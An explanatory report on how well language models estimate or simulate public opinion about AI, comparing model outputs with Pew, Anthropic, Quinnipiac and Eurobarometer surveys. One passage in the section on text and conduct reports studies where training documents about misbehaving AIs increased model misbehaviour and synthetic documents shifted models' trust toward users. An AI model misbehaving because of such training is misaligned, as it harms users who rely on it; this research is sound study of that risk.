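# How accurately language models predict what the public thinks about AI

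## What it means for a model to expect something of the public

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict text from enormous collections of human writing. Much of that writing is about what people think, so a model will usually give an answer when asked how the public feels about a subject. If a polling organisation has asked the public the same question, anyone can check the model's answer against the results. Attitudes to artificial intelligence (AI) are a slightly unusual case because the model is estimating what people think of systems like itself.

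In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026), a US polling organisation, asked 3,488 American adults how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. Of these, 52% were more concerned than excited, 37% were equally concerned and excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned. The margin of error was plus or minus 1.8 percentage points. If someone asks a model what share of American adults is more concerned than excited about AI, a good answer is around 52%. An answer of 70% is 18 points too high.

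The phrase "what the model thinks the public thinks" is ambiguous because researchers have applied it to several quite different measurements.

### Three ways of asking

The simplest method is to ask the model what share of US adults would choose each answer option. Its reply is the model's *stated expectation*. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) calls this task estimation, and requires the model to give a percentage for every option, with the percentages summing to 100.

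A researcher can instead have the model answer the survey as a retired Republican, then as a young nurse in Ohio, and so on through a few hundred described people, and then add up the answers. This is *persona simulation*, which Grief-Albert and colleagues call emulation. Each reply represents one described person, and the predicted distribution of public opinion comes only from the total. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) draws the same contrast between "LLM-as-an-expert" prompts, which request a third-party forecast, and "LLM-as-a-subject" prompts, which request role-play.

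It is also possible to leave the public out altogether. Put Pew's question to the model with nobody to imitate, and the reply is *the model's own answer*. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, collected answers of this kind to 1,498 Pew questions and compared them with those of the US public. The typical disagreement was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. One OpenAI model of the time, text-davinci-003, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. ("Own" is a convenience here. Santurkar and colleagues treat such answers as reflections of the people who shaped the model.)

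The same model could give three different results on the Pew item, as in this example with invented figures. When asked for its own view, the model always answers "equally concerned and excited", which could be misread as a prediction that 100% of the public is ambivalent. When it role-plays a thousand adults, 75% of its answers are "more concerned than excited", because that is the likeliest answer for most of the descriptions. When asked what share of the public is more concerned than excited, its estimate is 50%. Only this last figure is close to the poll result.

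In *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, Li and Yu (2026) told ten models to answer as an investor and gave them a survey that other economists had earlier given to American retail investors. The real investors' concern about climate change was spread fairly evenly across low, moderate and high. Every model's answers were in the high category, with about 82% of all replies "very concerned" and the rest "extremely concerned". Treated as a simulated public, these replies include no one with low or moderate concern, but they don't show that the models believe investors are unanimous, because a role-played answer reveals only what the model has one investor say.

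Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, ran the comparison on a single model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They took 84 political questions from a large 2022 US survey and split respondents into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender. For each of the 1,680 combinations they had the model answer twenty times as a member of the group, and separately asked it for the group's whole distribution. The direct request came closer to the real answers in 77% of cases. The role-played members agreed with one another far too much, and often all twenty gave the identical reply. (Where the real group was itself nearly unanimous, that fault sometimes turned into an advantage.)

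Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto had already named this the "knowledge-to-simulation gap" in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024). A model can describe a distribution more accurately than it can produce one by sampling, and they found the gap even for a biased coin. On the nine distributional tasks in *BehaviorBench* (2026), a test suite for behavioural science, most general-purpose models were also more accurate when describing than when sampled, but the models that did well at one mostly did well at the other.

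The word "expects" fits the stated expectation best, because it is the only one of the three that is a claim about a population. It is a second-order belief, meaning a belief about what other people believe, and a poll can show it to be wrong. The model's own answer concerns nobody else. Persona simulation is a harder case because it contains an implicit picture of the public, and one could argue that this picture drives the model's behaviour, whatever expectation the model states.

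That objection can be tested, at least in part. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for treating a reported probability as the belief behind a model's choices. First, the report should contain all the relevant information the model has, so that an observer who knows the reported probability learns nothing more about the truth from the model's action. Second, the model's choices should shift systematically as the reported probability rises. They tested this on medical diagnosis, collecting the probabilities and the decisions in separate conversations. The actions did carry extra information, so the reports were imperfect summaries, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, likewise found that highly capable models "are usefully described as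 holding beliefs". These results are enough to justify using "belief" as shorthand, though whether they extend from diagnoses to beliefs about public opinion is a separate question.

### Where an expectation could come from

Developers build a model in stages. In *pretraining*, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict text from the web, books and other sources. The result is called a base model. Some developers add *midtraining*, a shorter stage of further training on text. *Post-training* then uses example replies, ratings and rewards to turn the model into an assistant.

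Pretraining text could teach a model about public attitudes in two ways. Some of it expresses attitudes, as in opinion columns, forum arguments and novels about robots, and some of it reports them, as when a newspaper writes up a Pew survey. A model trained on a lot of gloomy fiction could still give the right percentage if it had also learned the survey result. Persona simulation probably relies more on the expressed attitudes, and stated expectations more on the reports, though this is conjecture. Reports also go out of date. Grief-Albert and colleagues scored models trained on text running into 2024 and 2025 against a Pew survey from 2019, and they note that nobody knows whether such models reproduce the opinions of one period or a blend of several.

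Post-training can shift a model's opinions again. Santurkar and colleagues found that the answers of base models were closest to those of people with low incomes and moderate to conservative views, while the answers of models tuned on human feedback shifted towards those of liberal, educated and wealthy people. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found that assistants favour AI. Changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the salary the models predicted by about 10%. A model's own view may then affect its estimate of what other people think. Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, report that popular models show the false consensus effect, the human habit of overestimating how many others share one's beliefs. A post-trained model might therefore expect the public to like AI more than the public does. No single study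 here shows that, however, and the pro-AI bias could equally come from pretraining.

Post-training seems to help with direct questions, though it can distort other answers. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of three open models on 59 Pew questions about the economy. For the largest, Olmo 32B, post-training cut the average error of stated expectations from 22 points to 19 but raised the error of persona simulation from 27 points to 43. The smallest model's stated expectations got marginally worse by the same measure. One explanation they offer is that post-training steers the model into a single character, the Assistant. On this account, the Assistant draws on what the model has learned to answer factual questions, but a model asked to be a Republican produces the Assistant's impression of one, and its impressions of different people all come out alike. They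 also allow that post-training may simply make output less varied.

### Keeping score

Four measures recur in this literature, and each can look excellent while the simulated public is badly wrong.

*Mean bias* is the average simulated answer minus the average real one. With answers coded so that higher means more favourable to AI, a negative value describes a simulated public that likes AI less than the real public does. The *dispersion ratio* is the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the real ones, and a value below one means too little disagreement. *Total variation distance* compares the shares choosing each option. If p is the predicted share and q the real share, then

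TVD = ½ Σ |p − q|,

with the sum running over the options. It equals the share of answers that would have to move to make the two distributions match. *Correlation* runs from −1 to 1 and records whether predictions rise and fall with the real values, across people, groups or questions.

A simulation can match the public's average answer while understating how divided the public is. Suppose half the public answers 1 on a four-point scale and half answers 4, while half the simulated respondents answer 2 and half answer 3. Both averages are 2.5, so mean bias is zero. But the dispersion ratio is one third, and the total variation distance is 1, the worst possible score.

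The dispersion ratio has the opposite blind spot. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, had models answer European survey questions about AI at work, and on one index the answers from xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had a nearly perfect ratio of 0.97 with an average 0.42 points too unfavourable on a four-point scale. Nor is a low ratio always a defect. Someone who predicts each person's answer from that person's characteristics X, and always gives the average for people of that kind, must produce too little spread, because

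Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

and such predictions contain only the first term on the right. They leave out the disagreement among people who look alike on paper.

Total variation distance does not account for the order of the options. Santurkar and colleagues give the example of a public that unanimously answers "a great deal". A model that puts everyone at "a fair amount" and a model that puts everyone at "not at all" both score 1, the maximum distance, although the first is one step off and the second is three. They therefore prefer the Wasserstein distance, which measures how many steps the predicted answers would have to move to match the real ones. Correlation is unaffected by errors in level or scale. A forecaster who puts concern 20 points too high in every age group still scores a perfect 1. In tests by Grief-Albert and colleagues, the post-trained Olmo 32B had a correlation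 of 0.59 with the real pattern of differences between political and social groups, but it made those differences about twice their true size.

To see how the measures relate, suppose a forecaster in June 2026 still predicts the shares Pew found in November 2021.

| Answer | Forecast (2021 shares) | Poll, June 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 52% | −15 |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45% | 37% | +8 |
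| More excited than concerned | 18% | 9% | +9 |

If we leave out people who gave no answer, the absolute differences add up to 32. The total variation distance is half that, or 16 points. (The 2026 column sums to 98; rescaling it to 100 still gives 16.) This makes the stale forecast mediocre but not unreasonable. A forecaster who knew nothing and assigned a third of the public to each answer would be about 24 points out, while Claude Opus 4.6, the best estimator tested by Grief-Albert and colleagues, was out by 14 points on average on their economic questions.

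The forecast looks worse on net concern, the share more concerned minus the share more excited. Net concern is 19 points in the forecast and 43 in the poll, so the forecast understates it by more than half. If the three answers are coded as −1, 0 and +1, with excitement positive, the mean bias is about +0.24, meaning that the forecast makes the public friendlier to AI than it is. The dispersion ratio is about 1.1, which on its own would suggest little error.

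Correlation needs several groups, and Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports results for four age groups. From youngest to oldest, the shares more concerned than excited were 31%, 34%, 41% and 43% in 2021, and 55%, 51%, 47% and 59% in 2026. The correlation between the two years is about 0.07. Four groups are too few for a reliable correlation, but the 2021 age pattern clearly does not predict the 2026 one. Pew worded the question differently in 2021, which could explain some of the change. It probably explains only a small part, since the present wording found almost the same level of concern in December 2022, 38%, as the 2021 wording had.

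### From text to conduct

An error in a forecast matters more if it has a systematic cause and consequences. The main hypothesis of interest is that training text misrepresents what the public thinks of AI, that the model's expectations inherit the error, and that these expectations change how the model behaves, for example by making it more guarded or less cooperative. The usual worry is that news and fiction dwell on fear, so the model expects more hostility than exists. That would require a negative mean bias, but the stale forecaster described above errs in the positive direction.

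No study yet seems to trace one error through this whole chain, and evidence for one link is little evidence for the others. Showing that text misrepresents public attitudes requires measuring the attitudes in the text and comparing them with a poll from the same period. *AI as We Describe It* (2025), for example, does part of this measurement by comparing how professionals and the public portray language models in health. But public discussion differs from training data because developers filter and reweight the text they collect.

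Showing that the expectation inherits the error is harder, because stale polls, post-training and the model's own answer could all produce the same mistake. The cleanest method is to train copies of one model on texts that differ only in the attitudes they portray, then ask each copy about the public. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) did something similar with an open model, Qwen3-32B. They trained copies on matched synthetic documents that described the users of AI chatbots as mostly helpful to others, mostly exploitative, or driven by more neutral motives. When documents about exploitative users made up only 1% of the training text, the model endorsed that description 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on ordinary web text. Training text can evidently change a model's stated expectations about people. But these documents described users' motives, so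 the experiment leaves open whether ordinary coverage of attitudes to AI has a similar effect.

To test the third link, the one to conduct, researchers have to change what a model expects of people and then observe what it does. Showing that gloomy text makes a model behave badly isn't enough. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found that adding documents about misbehaving AIs to pretraining increased misbehaviour, and that the effect weakened but survived post-training. This is the idea of self-fulfilling misalignment, and it requires no expectation about the public, since the model may simply be copying the AIs it has read about. Kumar and colleagues used a trust game, in which one player sends money that is then tripled and the other decides how much to return. Models trained on exploitative users generally expected less back from strangers and sent less. But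 when the other player was an AI user with a record of ten fair exchanges, the models trained on helpful and on exploitative users forecast almost the same return ($15.2 for one and $14.9 for the other). The stated forecasts therefore can't explain why those trained on helpful users sent about $8.6 and those trained on exploitative users about $3.7.

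## What people say about AI when pollsters ask

Pew Research Center has asked American adults six times since November 2021 whether they are more concerned than excited about AI, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The current version of the question, in *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), refers to "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life". The order of the two one-sided answers varies between respondents, and the balanced answer always comes last. The table shows the results in percent, including the share more concerned than excited in two of the age groups.

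| Survey | More concerned | Equally | More excited | Concerned, ages 18–29 | Concerned, ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 31 | 41 |
| Dec 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 29 | 43 |
| Jul–Aug 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 | 59 |
| Aug 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 39 | 56 |
| Jun 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 | 52 |
| Jun 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 55 | 47 |

Nearly all of the rise in concern came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. It followed the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, though a series of polls can't show what caused it. Since the summer of 2023 the share has stayed between 50% and 52%, and differences that small could be sampling error. So a model that had learned the 2023 result, and nothing later, could still give the right national figure.

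In 2023, people aged 50 to 64 were 17 points more likely than adults under 30 to be mainly concerned about AI. By June 2026, they were 8 points less likely. Concern had risen to 55% among the under-30s, a majority for the first time, and fallen by 12 points among the older group, so the two changes roughly cancelled out in the national total. Samples of single age groups are smaller and noisier than the full sample, but these changes are large. They matter particularly for persona simulation, because a model that portrays older people as more worried is relying on a pattern that no longer holds between these two groups.

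The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce jobs, by contrast, is still rising. In June 2026, 71% told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, while 5% expected more. Among adults under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%.

### The same public, a different question

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent American surveys to see how much question wording affects results about AI. In the Pew and Gallup surveys, which offer a middle answer, only 9% chose the positive one. When Quinnipiac University asked in March 2026 whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34% said good, 55% said harm, and 11% gave neither answer. A model that predicts a positive share of 34% would therefore match the Quinnipiac result but be 25 points too high for the Pew and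 Gallup questions.

All five surveys had more negative answers than positive ones. Roser takes this as evidence that the overall picture is consistent, which seems right for general opinions of AI. Answers to narrower questions are less consistent. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults from February, which asked about AI's effect on the respondents themselves as well as on society. The next table compares some of its results with the Quinnipiac question and the two Pew questions from June.

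| What Americans were judging in 2026 | Favourable | Unfavourable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots' effect on their own productivity | about 30% | 5% | +25 |
| AI's effect on them personally over 20 years | about 25% | 31% | −6 |
| Whether AI will do more good or harm | 34% | 55% | −21 |
| Feelings about more AI in daily life | 9% | 52% | −43 |
| Number of jobs in 20 years | 5% | 71% | −66 |
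| Security of their personal information | 3% | about 70% | −67 |

One person could give the favourable answer in the first row and the unfavourable answer in the fifth without any contradiction, because a chatbot that speeds up my work may also put somebody else out of a job. (The first row would probably look different if everyone used chatbots. About half of American adults don't.)

The largest of the American surveys asked about hopes and fears separately. It was the first wave of the Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026), for which the polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Anthropic, which commissioned the survey, develops Claude and has a commercial interest in how the public sees AI, but only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. That was the lowest figure for any institution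 on the list, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts.

When asked for their top three hopes for AI, 48% of respondents chose curing diseases such as cancer and 36% chose helping people with disabilities. The most common fear was job loss, at 64%, followed by cognitive dependency (people losing the ability to think for themselves) at 56% and misinformation at 52%. The percentages for hopes and fears aren't directly comparable because the questions had different formats. Respondents picked three hopes from a list of 17, so even someone with little enthusiasm for AI had reason to name a few. For fears, they could flag as many of 20 harms as they liked, and Anthropic counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried", the second-lowest of five steps. A stricter cut-off would have lowered the percentages for fears, but even with this one, fewer than half of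 respondents were counted as worried about each of the other 17 harms.

The format of the question also changes how alarmed people seem about extreme risks. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked directly about a threat to human survival, and 73% were somewhat or very concerned. Anthropic's respondents chose from a long list, and they picked criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue".

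A model could also be right about one question on regulation and badly wrong about the next, because most people want the government to act but doubt that it will do so well. In Anthropic's survey, 71% wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI. In Quinnipiac's, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten think the government should prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. But Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

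About two-thirds of Pew's respondents said AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% said too slowly. Yet when Anthropic asked which measures would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, only 27% put slowing development among their top three, compared with 47% for making companies legally liable for harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that the public wants to slow AI down but not stop it, and is optimistic about scientific advances but worried about jobs.

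Party differences on these questions can reverse quickly. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI. By February 2026, the figures were 61% and 74%. A model that had learned the earlier result would be wrong about both the size of the gap and which party was more sceptical.

### Who answers the survey

Roser left out every poll based on an opt-in panel, which anyone can sign up to, because such panels can produce badly wrong results. One opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question and got 3%. YouGov's panel is also opt-in, so the margin of error that Anthropic gives, plus or minus 0.6 points, covers random variation within the panel but not the difference between people who join panels and people who don't. The results aren't necessarily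 wrong, and YouGov used quotas and weights to match the population on age, gender, education and ethnicity, but the enormous sample provides less certainty than its size suggests.

People who take online surveys can be much more likely than the general public to have used AI. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) asked 2,002 adults whether chatbots would create more harms or more benefits, on a slider from 0 (more harms) to 100 (more benefits). In December 2025 the average was 56.7 and the median was 60, which suggests a mildly favourable public. But the respondents came from Prolific, a website whose members volunteer for online studies, and were matched to the UK population on age, gender and region, though not on familiarity with AI. Of the sample, 92.7% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% of the UK public in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC that the paper cites.

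People who used chatbots at least weekly scored almost 19 points higher on the slider than everyone else, after allowing for age, gender, education and politics. That is enough for a rough correction. About 68% of the sample were weekly users, compared with 35% of the public in the Ipsos study. Bringing the sample's share down to 35% would lower the average by about

(0.68 − 0.35) × 18.9 ≈ 6 points,

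which takes it to about 50, the exact middle of the scale. The calculation assumes that the infrequent users on Prolific feel the same way as infrequent users elsewhere, and they may well be keener, since they are all comfortable enough online to have joined. Enock and Margetts themselves warn that their sample is probably more digitally engaged than the country at large, though they apply the warning to their estimates of use and not to the attitude score.

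*The British reserve*, which draws on Ipsos' 2026 AI Monitor, reports that 62% of Britons said products and services using AI made them nervous, and only 29% said they were excited by them. The Ipsos and Prolific surveys disagree only about the positive feelings. On Prolific, 70% were worried about the potential risks of chatbots, which is if anything more than the share who told Ipsos they were nervous. But 77% were also enthusiastic about the possible benefits, so at least 47% must have agreed with both statements. Some of that enthusiasm probably comes from the sample and some from the wording, because it is easier to be enthusiastic about *possible* benefits than to be excited by the AI products one actually encounters.

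Global Dialogues, an international survey series run by the Collective Intelligence Project, has found even warmer attitudes to chatbots. Agnew, the project's research director, reports that 56.6% of participants trusted AI chatbots and 15.5% distrusted them, while 34.6% trusted the companies that make them and 36.9% distrusted those companies. The same people gave both answers, so the contrast is useful whatever the sample looks like, and a model that predicts a single level of trust in AI will miss it. The levels themselves are harder to interpret because Agnew does not explain how the project recruits its participants, who come from more than 70 countries. About a thousand answered some of the questions. They seem to be unusually heavy users. Nearly half said they turned to AI for emotional support every week, whereas only one American in ten in Pew's February survey reported using chatbots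 for emotional support at all. Some of that gap may reflect real differences between countries. Still, researchers who test language models against these answers as the truth about world opinion, as some do, are probably testing them against the opinions of keen users.

In Anthropic's survey, 54% of those who used AI at work every day were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who never used it. Using AI may make people like it more, but people who already like a technology are also more likely to take it up. In *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026), Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, says that Gallup's data have the same pattern and can't show which causes which.

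Users are more favourable on some questions but not all. About 6% of Anthropic's respondents used AI daily both at work and at home. They trusted AI companies more than other respondents did, but 74% of them wanted government involvement, compared with 71% of the whole sample. Younger Americans use chatbots far more than older ones do, but Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30 were more likely than older adults to expect AI to harm both society and themselves. A model that predicted attitudes from usage alone would therefore do poorly when comparing generations in the United States, although it would do well when comparing individuals in Britain.

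### From one country to another

Two large international surveys published five days apart in September 2026 had contrasting headlines, the first pessimistic about AI and the second optimistic. In the first, by Pew, more people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs than to increase it in 34 of 37 countries, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). Israel was the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. Diego-Rosell's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (2026) presented the second survey, by Gallup and Microsoft, which also covered 37 countries and found more optimism than concern. Chalfant's *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (2026) reports that more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of them. The exceptions, according to Gault, were the United States,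 Egypt and Palestine.

The Pew and Gallup findings can both be right. Pew asked people to weigh their excitement about the spread of AI in daily life against their concern. Across its countries, a median of 41% said they were equally excited and concerned, and 37% said they were more concerned. Gallup measured emotional responses to AI, so someone who finds AI interesting but is uneasy about where it is heading could easily count as positive for Gallup and concerned for Pew. The two surveys may also have covered different countries. Anyone scoring a model's prediction of "what the world thinks of AI" could therefore mark it right or wrong depending on which report they used.

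The surveys do agree that Americans are unusually worried. In Pew's 2025 survey, only Italy matched the American level of concern, about 50%, compared with 19% in India and 16% in South Korea (Axios, *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety*, 2025). Ipsos (2026) found that 29% of people in North America were excited by AI products and 65% were nervous about them. In the Asia-Pacific region, 64% were excited and 52% were nervous, so some people must be both. A model that has mostly absorbed American attitudes will therefore tend to overestimate how worried people in other countries are, even if it predicts Americans' views perfectly.

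Gaps between groups also vary by country. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* gives Greece as an extreme case, with 59% of people aged 50 and over more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 18% of those under 35. The age gap in the United States was small. In Greece, 20% of people who were online almost constantly were more concerned than excited, compared with 52% of those online less often, so polls that use internet panels may understate concern there.

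Despite these large national differences, telling a model a person's nationality helps only a little in predicting that person's answers. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 2024 data from 29 countries on worry about job losses, driverless cars and surgery by robots. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes, and the rest was disagreement among people in the same country.

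This is compatible with Pew's results, as a little arithmetic shows. Suppose the share of people who are mainly concerned averages 34% across equally weighted countries, with a standard deviation of 10 points, so that some countries are near 20% and others near 50%. If each person counts as 1 when mainly concerned and 0 otherwise, the fraction of all variation that lies between countries is

0.10² / (0.34 × 0.66) ≈ 0.045,

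or under 5%. Large gaps between national averages can coexist with enormous disagreement inside every nation. For persona simulation this is an awkward fact. A model that has each simulated Korean give the typical Korean answer might reproduce the national ranking and still leave out almost all of the disagreement that pollsters find.

Bautista and colleagues also found that people's reactions depended on what the AI was for. Americans were more worried than the international average about job losses and driverless cars, but about as worried as average about robotic surgery. Respondents in Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable with the cars and the surgery.

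South Korea is perhaps the best example of why one word can't sum up a public's view of AI. Its people were the least concerned about AI in Pew's 2025 survey, yet a year later 76% of them expected it to reduce the number of jobs, level with Australia and ahead of the United States. A model that predicted favourable views in South Korea would have done well on the first question and terribly on the second, and the reverse holds for one that predicted hostility. Anyone judging whether a model's predictions of public opinion are too negative or too positive therefore has to specify which people, which question and which year.

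## Simulated Europeans answering questions about AI at work

One test of simulated opinion about AI uses a survey from Eurobarometer, the EU's official survey programme. In April and May 2024, the polling company Verian interviewed 26,415 people in the 27 EU countries. Verian selected them at random and spoke to them at home, or by video in a few countries, so the survey avoids the problems of opt-in panels. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) reports the results.

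When interviewers asked Europeans about robots and AI in the workplace generally, 62% were positive and 32% negative. They also asked about eight ways an employer might use digital technologies, including AI, and opinions depended heavily on the use.

| What the employer does with the technology | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Improves workers' safety and security | 67% | 25% |
| Allocates tasks or manages shifts | 49% | 44% |
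| Collects, processes and stores workers' personal data | 44% | 49% |
| Gathers extra information on job applicants | 43% | 50% |
| Selects job applicants | 36% | 57% |
| Assesses workers' performance | 36% | 57% |
| Monitors workers | 31% | 63% |
| Fires workers automatically | 16% | 78% |

D'Ecclesiis and colleagues had four language models answer the survey in these people's place. They kept respondents aged 18 to 65 who weren't retired and had no missing answers, which left 10,935 people for one of their three outcomes and 12,583 for the other two. For each person, they wrote a profile from the interview that left out the answers the model had to supply. It included the person's country, age, gender, education, household, occupation, workplace size, money worries, life satisfaction, internet use and interest in politics. It also included their view of the EU, trust in how their country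 applies its laws, and exposure to AI at work.

The four models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast in its non-reasoning mode. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues chose them partly for cost and speed, so stronger models might do better. Each model received a profile and all the questions in a single request, with instructions to simulate a real individual, use only the attributes provided and answer each question with a number from 1 to 4. Every real respondent therefore has one simulated counterpart per model, so a difference between the real and simulated averages can't come from a difference in who took part.

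To summarise the answers, they averaged them into three indices, coded so that a higher score is more favourable to the technology:

- *General views* covers the impact of digital technologies on the economy, society, quality of life and social security benefits, and whether robots and AI are good for society.
- *Effects on work* covers five questions, such as whether AI is needed for boring jobs and whether it can make accurate decisions.
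- *Workplace uses* covers the eight uses in the table above.

The second index is more favourable to AI than its name suggests. It leaves out the statement that AI will destroy more jobs than it creates, which 66% of Europeans agreed with. It also counts agreement that AI speeds up work as favourable, although a faster pace can be bad for workers. The study therefore can't show whether the models exaggerate people's fears about jobs.

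### Too negative about what employers do with AI

The next table gives each model's mean bias in points on the four-point scale and, in brackets, in standard deviations of the real answers.

| Model | General views | Effects on work | Workplace uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.07 (+0.12) | −0.07 (−0.11) | −0.26 (−0.39) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.02 (−0.03) | +0.07 (+0.11) | −0.27 (−0.42) |
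| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.01 (−0.02) | +0.15 (+0.24) | −0.33 (−0.51) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.18 (−0.31) | −0.42 (−0.71) | −0.69 (−1.05) |

D'Ecclesiis and colleagues don't list the real standard deviations, but their supplement makes it possible to work them out. It gives the standard deviation of the simulated answers for three of the models, and dividing that by the model's dispersion ratio gives the real one. For GPT's workplace index the result is

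0.530 / 0.813 ≈ 0.65,

and the Gemini and Grok figures lead to the same number. The real standard deviations for general views and effects on work are about 0.58 and 0.60.

The real respondents averaged about 2.38 on the eight-question index of workplace uses, where 2 means "somewhat negative" and 3 means "somewhat positive". The simulated respondents averaged 2.12 for Claude, 2.11 for GPT, 2.05 for Gemini and 1.69 for Grok. Claude's bias is equivalent to every person answering one step more negatively on two of the eight questions, and Grok's to their doing so on five or six. If the real scores roughly follow a bell curve, Claude's average simulated score would be at about the 35th percentile of real respondents, and Grok's at about the 15th.

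Three of the four models predicted general views of AI almost exactly, so they weren't simply portraying Europeans as hostile to it. On AI's effects on work, two models were too favourable and two were too unfavourable. All four erred in the same direction only on workplace uses, where their errors were much larger than on general views. The simulated workers were less accepting than real workers of software being used to help recruit, schedule, monitor and evaluate them. This pattern may not hold everywhere, since a test on American respondents, described in the next section, found the opposite error for hiring algorithms.

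Automatic dismissal is easily the least popular use, but most of the bias must come from more ordinary uses, even for Claude, which has the smallest bias. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues report only the combined index, so the bias can't be checked question by question, but the most that dismissal could contribute can be estimated. Because 54% of Europeans were already "very negative" about it, the real average on that question must be around 1.6 or 1.7, and the lowest possible score is 1. A model that answered "very negative" for everyone on that question would therefore lower the eight-question index by less than 0.1.

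These results all come from persona simulation, so they don't show how the models would estimate European opinion if asked directly. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues never asked, for example, what share of workers approves of automated shift planning, and Claude might well have given a good estimate. The instruction to use only the attributes in the profile also discourages a model from using a memorized poll result. The study's finding that simulated Europeans are too negative about employers' uses of AI is therefore not evidence that the models would estimate real Europeans to be that negative.

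### Too little disagreement, and weak predictions of individuals

To find out how much the profiles reveal about a person's opinions, D'Ecclesiis and colleagues also trained four conventional statistical models on the real answers. They trained each model on nine-tenths of the respondents, used it to predict the answers of the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had a prediction for everyone. The most accurate model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. In each cell below, the three numbers refer to general views, effects on work and workplace uses, in that order.

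| Source of the answers | Dispersion ratio | Correlation with each person's real answers | Correlation across countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.54 / 0.54 / 0.38 | 0.40 / 0.35 / 0.36 | 0.70 / 0.63 / 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.85 / 0.79 / 0.81 | 0.38 / 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.48 / 0.40 / 0.19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.78 / 0.71 / 0.55 | 0.39 / 0.37 / 0.36 | 0.73 / 0.61 / 0.60 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.33 / 0.97 / 0.56 | 0.37 / 0.35 / 0.29 | 0.58 / 0.50 / 0.19 |
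| Random forest | 0.48 / 0.45 / 0.55 | 0.52 / 0.50 / 0.54 | not compared |

Every model produced too little disagreement about workplace uses of AI, and the spread of answers from Claude's simulated respondents was little more than a third of the real spread. A narrow spread is normal for the random forest, which predicts averages, but it is more of a problem in a simulated public, which should include people who disagree with others like themselves.

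The Wasserstein distance measures how far the simulated answers would have to move to match the real ones, which helps to separate negative bias from a lack of disagreement among the simulated respondents. If a model's answers were too low throughout the range, the distance would equal the size of the bias. Grok's are nearly equal on workplace uses, with a distance of 0.70 and a bias of −0.69, so its simulated workforce is more negative throughout the range. Claude's distance of 0.41 is well above its bias of 0.26 because some of its answers are too positive. Its simulated workforce has too few people who are comfortable with these uses and too few who strongly object.

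The correlations show that the language models used some of the information in the profiles, but much less than the profiles contain. On workplace uses, Claude's answers account for about 13% of the variation among people (the square of 0.36), compared with 29% for the random forest. The random forest had the advantage of training on thousands of real answers to the same questions, including the average in each country, while the language models were given none. Even so, the best statistical model left about 70% of the variation unexplained, so no one could reasonably be expected to predict most individuals' answers accurately from these profiles.

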